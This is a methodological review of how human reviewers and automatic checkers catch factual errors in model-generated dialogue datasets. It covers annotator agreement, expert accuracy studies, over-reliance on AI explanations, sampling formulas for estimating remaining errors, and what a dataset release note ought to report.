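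Das and colleagues planted errors in some of 600 dialogue examples and had at least three online workers label each one. The workers' agreement with one another was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but their agreement with the answer key averaged 0.76. Some of the gap may come from planted errors that happened to be true, but the workers probably also shared some mistakes.

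How much reviewers agree depends heavily on what they can compare the text with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged 17 models' answers to Arabic questions against verified answers and supporting evidence. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators saw an original text beside an altered version, and kappa averaged 0.83. The three people who labelled real chats for Ren and colleagues had no answer key, and their kappa was 0.591.

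These projects differ in other ways too, but a similar contrast appears within a single study. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had online workers mark several kinds of fault in model-written text. The workers' agreement, on a different measure corrected for chance, was 0.94 for whether the model had refused a request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 for factual errors. A kappa of 0.95 from people with an answer key is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do if they had to look up the facts themselves.

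Researchers can also raise agreement by changing the labels. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual collection of model-written claims, at first had a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant information. That label caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so the researchers dropped it and filtered out ambiguous samples. This is reasonable for a test set, but a reviewer who must call every claim true or false cannot record that a search was inconclusive.

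### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

In the study behind the DeepFact-Eval checker, Huang and colleagues measured expert accuracy directly. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in their area and wrote six research questions about that area. Three AI research systems wrote long reports in reply, and each student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The researchers picked about 40 important or risky claims per report, and the students judged whether published sources supported them.

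About a quarter of the claims were known-answer items, whose truth value the researchers already knew and which they had hidden among the others. They aimed for one supported item to every four unsupported ones. They made the unsupported items by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes they had seen models make, such as citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The supported items were narrow, cited statements that a model and then a person had checked. The students knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. When the researchers later showed them how the items had been made, the students accepted 99.3% of the answers, so the answer key seems sound.

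Working without AI help, the students got only 87 of the 143 known-answer items in the test set right (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Since 120 of the 143 were planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

For a dataset maker, the more useful figure is sensitivity, the share of false claims that a checker catches. The totals give a range for it. If the students judged all 23 supported items correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53.3%. If they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87, or 72.5%. So they missed at least a quarter of the errors and possibly almost half. However, fifteen reports at three per student implies only five students, so one unusually careless student could have lowered the score by several points.

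### Judging a disputed verdict

The students did much better when they had a program's evidence to judge. After the first round, Huang and colleagues ran three more, each with a stronger program checking the same claims. Where the program's verdict differed from the current label, a student compared the reasons for each and changed the label only if the program's evidence was better. The students did not know how good each program was, and were warned that both its verdicts and their own contained errors. Accuracy on the known-answer items rose from 60.8% in the first round to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% in the next three.

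The published percentages for the first of these audits correspond to the following counts:

| Student alone | Program | Student after the audit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The students were right on 87 items alone and 115 after the audit, compared with 104 for the program alone. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and gave up a right answer in only four of the 23 disputes where they had been right. The student and the program agreed on another 80 items, and both were wrong on 16 of them. The audit did not correct those 16 errors because it dealt only with disagreements.

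Not all of the improvement should be credited to auditing. The students checked the same claims several times, and no comparison group rechecked the claims without a program. The programs also improved from round to round, so a student who accepted every correction might have done well by the end. But in at least the first audit, the students were more accurate than the program, so they could not simply have accepted its verdicts.

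The work took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the test set, the first round used 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audits used the rest. Huang and colleagues calculated that the final accuracy would have been 89.5% if the students had audited a random three quarters of the disputes, and 76.2% if they had audited a quarter.

### From research reports to dialogue turns

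Human checkers probably do better on a typical dialogue turn than the 60.8% suggests. A reviewer can confirm the date of the Refugee Convention with one search, but a difficult claim in a research report can take hours to check. The researchers also deliberately chose risky claims and planted subtle errors. In other respects the students had an easier job. They were specialists who only had to check facts, while DIALOCONAN's reviewers were interns who also had to make the dialogues sound natural. Many claims in a research report also come with a citation, which a counterspeaker seldom gives.

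A closer comparison comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which 475 online workers judged 1,918 sentences from replies by the chatbot Gemini to its users. The workers could search the web, but the researchers had not selected them for skill at checking facts. The workers spent an average of about 2.4 minutes on each sentence, and their individual judgments matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. Those labels came from other human raters whom the researchers considered high-quality, so some labels may also be wrong.

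Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings on average, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy to 80.6%. If five workers were each right 75.1% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the workers tended to get the same sentences wrong, so hiring more of them would help less than this calculation implies.

People and programs seem to share fewer mistakes. In the first DeepFact audit, the student and the program were both wrong on 16 items, close to the 15 or so expected by chance. Jain and colleagues also used an AI checker with web search, which was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority verdict. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy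 to 89.3%.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared online workers' labels with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a neutral standard, but the effect is plausible. This effect matters for counterspeech, where writers usually want their replies to sound confident.

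Many people also rely on signs that a fluent invention lacks. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had encountered hallucinations said they recognized them mainly by poor content quality. The invented Eurostat claim is well written, so it would not make them suspicious.

Expert checkers can be less reliable outside their specialty. In a pilot for the DeepFact study, a PhD-level annotator who specialized in training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, although both topics concern language models. Huang and colleagues also noticed that attention declined over long sessions. These are observations from a pilot rather than measured effects. The first still matters for a counterspeech project that covers several target groups and countries, because its reviewers will often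 have to judge claims outside their specialty.

Checkers can miss errors even with the source attached, if the source is long. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that even the most vigilant annotators may miss a subtle error in a long text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started with errors that earlier annotators had described, then added others that a model suggested and the researchers checked by hand. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so the first count included at most 76% of them.

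Time pressure presumably makes reviewers less accurate, but none of the experiments described here gave them different time limits. Checking took 25 minutes per claim for DeepFact, compared with 2.4 minutes per sentence in the Google study, mostly because the DeepFact claims were harder.

### When the assistant is wrong

Giving reviewers an AI assistant saves time but can make them worse at catching the assistant's mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 online workers, who had no time limit, and 200 claims that people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were false, so guessing would be right about half the time. One group saw only the claim, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and another saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which reached the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

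| What the workers saw | Accuracy, all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Workers had almost the same overall accuracy with the passages as with the explanation, but those who read a wrong explanation did worse than those who had no help at all. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice a problem. Showing workers arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not make them more accurate than the passages alone did.

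Checkers still rely too much on AI assistants, although newer ones are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 and should be wrong less often. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance and found that verdicts, explanations and confidence scores led to over-reliance, while search results and quoted evidence alone did not. When workers received only evidence, the combined accuracy of people and program rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped making a difference, and the forms of help that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations made checking faster but were associated with poorer detection of AI errors.

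The DeepFact students saw verdicts and reasons too, yet the program rarely misled them. They were specialists, and they had already committed to an answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that research on explanations has produced conflicting results overall. It therefore seems safest to record the reviewer's own verdict before showing the evidence.

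### Common safeguards and what they miss

**Training and feedback** mainly remove careless work. Das and colleagues hired workers with high approval ratings for an earlier round of labelling, but they still made errors at first. A graduate student checked random samples and sent feedback, especially to workers who had chosen the same answer ten times in a row. If a worker had been warned three times, the researchers discarded that worker's careless answers. They rejected 21% of the tasks, and agreement on the rest was 0.74. Discarding poor work usually raises agreement, so 0.74 does not show how much the workers learned. This kind of feedback also won't catch a careful worker who believes a false claim, unless the student happens to check that answer and knows the claim is false.

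Double review catches mistakes that only one checker makes. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) had two annotators check every sentence in HELM, a collection of model-written continuations of Wikipedia articles. The annotators searched Wikipedia first and then Google, and marked a sentence unverifiable if the top 20 results did not confirm it. The researchers kept only the sentences on which both annotators agreed.

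Keeping only the labels on which two reviewers agree works better when each reviewer is more accurate. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of claims, and about 6% of those shared verdicts will be wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes, as the Google workers did, more of the shared verdicts will be wrong. This method also removes the hardest cases. That may be acceptable for single sentences, but the turns of a dialogue depend on one another, so someone has to settle each disagreement instead of dropping the turn.

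The two reviewers also have to work separately. In the DeepFact pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. A shared AI assistant can have the same effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labels, people's choices overlapped far more with GPT-4's after they saw its suggestions.

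Su and colleagues barred their annotators from using generative models, a sensible rule that is hard to enforce with remote workers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of the responses to an online survey. If two reviewers ask the same chatbot about the Eurostat figure, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A lead reviewer settles disputes but has no reason to look at a false claim that everyone approved. Ren and colleagues gave their lead annotator the final decision on disputed dialogues, so that person's mistakes went straight into the labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses one annotator's labels for all 900 answers, and uses the second annotator's labels only to measure reliability and for quality control. An error by the first annotator could therefore stay in the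 reference labels even if the second had noticed it.

Alansari and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement for one of their datasets, in which disputed items go to an expert in the subject. Seniority is a poor substitute for subject knowledge. In the DeepFact pilot, faculty members were often less attuned to fine details than PhD students who followed the current literature.

**Known-answer items** are the only safeguard here that measures accuracy directly, but they have to be as hard as the real task. Hosking and colleagues included checks in which one of the two responses answered a different question. Workers rated that response lower more than 97% of the time but missed factual errors elsewhere. Such checks show that people are paying attention, but they don't show whether people can recognize an invented statistic.

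The items also need to include enough true claims, or a reviewer who rejects everything will score well. People often reject true statements by mistake. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly judged 75.1% of fake AI-written news items but only 65.8% of the true ones.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes by itself. Chen and colleagues trained a detection program on several collections. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.6% where a model had been told to write false answers, but only 66–69% where the errors had occurred naturally. People may not notice the same differences as the program. A project could reduce the risk by using false claims found in its own early drafts as test items, but it would still have no test items for false claims that its staff believe.

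## How much to check before release, and what to report with the data

Reviewers miss some errors in the claims they check, and they do not have time to check every claim in a large dataset. The dataset's makers therefore have to decide how many claims to check and which ones, then estimate how many errors remain.

### What a clean partial check is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who checks some of a text's claims, picked at random, and passes the text if none of them is false. If the text has *n* claims, *f* of them false, and the reviewer checks *b*, then

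chance of passing = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. Take a long dialogue with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer who checks five. There are 658,008 ways to pick the five claims, and 501,942 of them avoid both false ones, so the dialogue passes 76% of the time.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a text which passed has no false claims:

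trust after a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here *p* is the makers' estimate, before the check, of the probability that the text has no false claims, and *q* is the chance that a text with *f* false claims passes. Passing all five checks raises the probability of no false claims only slightly, from 50% to about 57%, or from 90% to 92%.

How sure the makers should be before they release a dialogue depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If publishing a bad dialogue does four times as much harm as publishing a good one does good, they should be at least 80% sure. Bańka and Chudziak assume even odds that a text is sound, and two false claims if it isn't. They calculate that being 80% sure then takes five checks in a text of 10 claims and 40 checks in a text of 80. Being 90% sure takes seven and 53 checks. For the 40-claim dialogue, the same formula gives 20 checks for 80% and 27 for 90%.

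These figures assume that a longer text has no more errors than a short one. With five checks and two false claims, trust in a text that passes falls from 82% at 10 claims to 53% at 80. If a fifth of the claims are false at every length, it falls only from 82% to 76% over the same range. Longer generated dialogues probably do contain more errors, so the real decline may be closer to the second case. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed their formulas on texts assembled from claims with known labels, but this mostly tests the arithmetic, because they built the texts to fit the model.

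### When the reviewer misses errors

The model also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every false claim they check. In the DeepFact study, PhD students working alone caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. If a reviewer who recognizes 60% of false claims checks all 40 claims in the dialogue, and the misses are independent, they catch both false claims only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so at least one remains 64% of the time.

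A second reviewer with the same sensitivity would reduce the 64% to 29% if the two reviewers missed errors independently. The improvement would be smaller in practice because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

To find out how sensitive their reviewers are, dataset makers can plant known errors in the data and count how many the reviewers find. Software engineers used this method in the 1970s, adding known bugs to a program to estimate how many real ones their testing had missed. The calculation has two steps:

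sensitivity = planted errors found ÷ errors planted

real errors left = real errors found × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ sensitivity

For example, a team might plant 50 errors in a dataset with 2,000 dialogues and 10,000 factual claims. Reviewers find 30 of the planted errors, a sensitivity of 60%, along with 90 real ones. At that rate, an estimated 60 real errors remain. With only 50 planted errors, however, the sensitivity could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, so between about 35 and 105 real errors could remain.

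The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. If the reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, 135 would remain. The makers also need to confirm that the 90 corrections were right, since reviewers sometimes reject true claims. They also have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before release, including the 20 the reviewers missed.

### Estimating the error rate of a whole dataset

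After the corrections, the makers could have new reviewers check a random sample of 300 claims. If they find no errors, the error rate is probably above zero but unlikely to be high. With a true rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This gives a 95% upper limit of about 1%, or 100 false claims in a dataset of 10,000 claims. In general, the limit is about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* claims contains no errors.

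*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial, and also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. If the new reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%, or 167 false claims. The clean sample is also weak evidence against the earlier estimate of 60 remaining errors, because if 60 did remain, these reviewers would still find none in 300 claims about a third of the time.

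An automatic checker can read every claim, but the share it flags is not the share that is false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. Rewritten for error rates, it is:

error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the checker flags. Huang and colleagues found that DeepFact-Eval had 75% sensitivity and a 12% false alarm rate. If a checker with those rates flagged 15% of a dataset's claims, the estimated error rate would be (15 − 12) ÷ (75 − 12), or about 5%.

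When errors are rare, the estimate depends mostly on the false alarm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about harmful posts. The makers have to measure that rate by having people label some claims. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. With 100 true and 100 false claims labelled, the 5% estimate would have a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, making it nearly useless. Labelling 1,000 true claims instead of 100 would cut the margin to about three points, but labelling 900 more false claims would barely change it.

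The labelled claims should come from the dataset itself. Lee and colleagues show that the correction also works with claims from elsewhere, provided the checker's accuracy depends only on whether a claim is true. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly. On biology questions, the gap between a Mistral model's sensitivity and its false alarm rate was 0.38 when it judged one model's answers and 0.09 when it judged another's. A gap of zero means the checker is no better than chance. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A sensitivity measured on research reports, such as DeepFact-Eval's, may therefore be a poor estimate of the checker's sensitivity on dialogues.

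### Why 300 claims can count as fewer

The 3/*n* rule treats each claim as a separate observation, but errors tend to cluster within dialogues. If the 300 claims came from 30 dialogues, and each dialogue's ten claims were either all true or all false, the sample would amount to only 30 observations. The upper limit would then be about 10% instead of 1%.

Real dialogues fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation is

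effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of claims checked per dialogue and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same dialogue. With ten claims per dialogue and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 claims are worth about 107, and the limit is about 3%. Checking one claim from each of 300 dialogues avoids the problem, but it takes longer because reviewers usually have to read the rest of a dialogue to understand the claim.

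Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, calculated 24 correlations between features of human-labelled counselling conversations, first treating each utterance as independent and then treating each recording as the unit. The second method widened the margins of error by a median factor of 1.725, about as much as cutting the sample to a third of its size would. In three other collections the two methods mostly led to the same conclusions, so the effect depends heavily on the data. These results are also for correlations, not error rates.

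The usual way to get a margin of error for grouped data is to resample whole groups, which here are dialogues. A program randomly draws as many dialogues as the sample contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples 82 scientific papers 10,000 times in this way, correcting each result for the errors of an automatic classifier. If the sample contains no errors, resampling does not help, because every new sample will contain none either, and it is safer to apply the 3/*n* rule to the number of dialogues.

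### Checking risky claims more often

A random sample is good for estimating the error rate but inefficient for finding errors, because most of the checked claims are probably true. Huang and colleagues instead chose claims from research reports by importance and risk. In one example of their scheme, 40% of the checks go to claims at the highest of five levels of importance, 35% to the second level, 20% to the third, 5% to the fourth and none to the lowest. Within each level, the chance of selection depends on whether an automatic checker flagged the claim as doubtful. For counterspeech, statistics and quotations would be obvious candidates for extra checks.

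Dataset makers can still estimate the overall error rate from such a sample if they know how likely each claim was to be chosen. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) shows that unequal chances of selection need not bias an estimate. The simplest method is to calculate each group's error rate separately and scale it up to the size of the group. This made-up example assumes that reviewers catch every error:

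| Kind of claim | In the dataset | Checked | Found false | Estimated false in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and quotations | 1,000 | 200 | 12 | 60 |
| Other facts | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 13 | 150 |

The reviewers found errors in 4.3% of the claims they checked, but the estimated rate for the dataset is 1.5%. A random sample of 300 would have turned up about four or five errors to correct, instead of 13. But the estimate is less precise, because the single error among the other facts represents 90 claims. By a standard formula for uneven samples, these 300 checks estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 123 random ones would. A group with no checks, like the lowest level in Huang and colleagues' example, adds nothing to the estimate, so the makers should check some claims of every kind.

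The likelihood of an error may not be the only thing to consider. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

review value = risk × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review

One test compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers to questions about finance and science, half of them wrong, of which only 144 could be reviewed. Nearly all the answers chosen by either ranking were wrong, but about 102 of those chosen by review value could be corrected directly from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk.

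The method worked partly by avoiding difficult errors. In one run, it reviewed none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, and more high-impact errors remained overall than with ranking by risk. The researchers also set the ease-of-repair scores themselves, and counted an error as fixed only if the evidence supplied a definite correction. A dialogue reviewer can also delete the claim. The invented Eurostat figure is easy to delete even if nobody can find the true one, so ease of repair should probably count for less in dialogue.

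### What reviewers judged before two releases

Some datasets go through several rounds of human review without a stated fact check. One example is *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models handle long conversations. Models generated the conversations, and trained annotators edited them. The annotators judged whether each conversation fitted its category of challenge, whether it was natural and realistic, and whether the six models being tested failed for fair reasons. Two further layers of reviewers, from a separate pool, then had to approve the result.

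This was careful work. Editing took an average of 73.6 minutes per conversation, compared with 154.4 minutes to write one from scratch, and the finished dataset has only 273 conversations. But the three published criteria don't include whether the statements in a conversation are true. A reviewer might still notice a false claim, and many of the conversations test skills for which an invented fact may not matter, such as remembering a nut allergy. It could matter in the part of the test that checks whether a model stays consistent with its earlier answers, because a model that corrected a false answer might fail.

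Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, checked their dialogues at several stages. Their dataset, STEER, contains 18,161 conversations about images, which they use to train and test models on refusing harmful requests. Three annotators judged whether each dialogue in a sample was plausible as a real conversation:

| Stage | Dialogues sampled | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot batch | 100 | 81% |
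| Last batch before large-scale generation | 100 | 89% |
| Final data for supervised training | 500 | 91% |
| Final data for reinforcement learning | 100 | 93% |
| Final test data | 100 | 92% |

Starting with small batches is a good idea because the makers can still change the rules for generating the rest. The percentages measure how often all three annotators agreed, whether they found a dialogue plausible or implausible, so they do not show how many dialogues passed. The increase from 81% to 89% could be due to chance, since each sample had only 100 dialogues.

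Neither result measures factual accuracy, nor does the expert's approval of a sample from DIALOCONAN. All three datasets had human review, but mainly for realism and fit to the task. Someone who needs accurate facts should find out what the reviewers were asked to judge.

### Errors found after release

LoCoMo is a widely used dataset for testing whether models remember long conversations. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, the paper that introduced it, describes how models generated the conversations from personas and timelines of events. People then checked and edited them for consistency and for agreement with the timelines.

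Users later found errors in the answers to LoCoMo's test questions. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which describes a memory system for language models, reports that several reference answers were inaccurate. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of 1,540 answers, or 6.4%. One answer named a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The name came from a search phrase for finding a stock photo, and the systems being tested never see that phrase. Another 24 questions attributed a statement to the wrong speaker.

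These errors are in the answer key, so a model that answers every question correctly would score only about 93.6%. They show that mistakes can survive human review and then spread. According to penfieldlabs, a later dataset called LoCoMo-Plus includes all 1,540 original questions unchanged, and people were still publishing new LoCoMo scores in March 2026. The errors don't show how many false claims the conversations themselves contain.

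LongMemEval, another test of long-term memory, corrected its dataset after release. A copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms dates the original to October 2024. In September 2025 the project released a new version without some chat sessions that interfered with the correct answers, along with a public log of the changes. A Hugging Face page for the new version describes it as a replacement for the original. The removed sessions were not necessarily false, but the same procedure would work equally well for invented facts. CONAN also deleted faulty pairs from its dataset.

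### What a release note should state

Many dataset makers already publish a datasheet, a document that describes how they made a dataset and what it is for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*. It is a natural place to describe the fact check. For the made-up dataset with 10,000 claims, the entries might be:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counted as an error | A claim about the real world that is false or for which reviewers found no source |
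| Claims checked | All 10,000 factual claims by the counterspeakers; none of the posters' rumours |
| Sources allowed | Official statistics and the attached fact-checking articles; no chatbots |
| Reviewers | Three trained interns, with one reading each dialogue |
| Errors found | 90, of which the reviewers replaced 65 and deleted 25 |
| Errors probably left | About 60 (35 to 105), because reviewers found 30 of 50 planted errors |
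| Later sample | New reviewers checked one claim from each of 300 dialogues and found no errors |
| Corrections | Users can report errors on the project page; each new version lists the changed turns and the reasons |

The number of errors found means little without an estimate of how many are left. A careful review of good data and a careless review of bad data could both produce 90 corrections. Makers who have not measured what share of errors their reviewers catch should say so, since readers may otherwise assume that the reviewers caught everything. If they checked only part of the data, they should also state how they chose it, because a sample of risky claims would overstate the dataset's error rate.

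Recording each claim's source and the date it was checked would also help. Users could then tell whether a pay figure was current in 2016 or 2026, and recheck a doubtful claim without starting again.

People see corrections only if they look for them. Permanent identifiers for dialogues and turns make corrections easier to find, because someone who has built a new dataset from an old version can look up which turns have changed. The makers should also keep earlier versions available, marked as out of date, so that researchers can reproduce results based on them. If a correction removes a counterspeaker's reply, it should also remove or change the rumour that the reply answered, or the new version will contain a false claim that nobody refutes.
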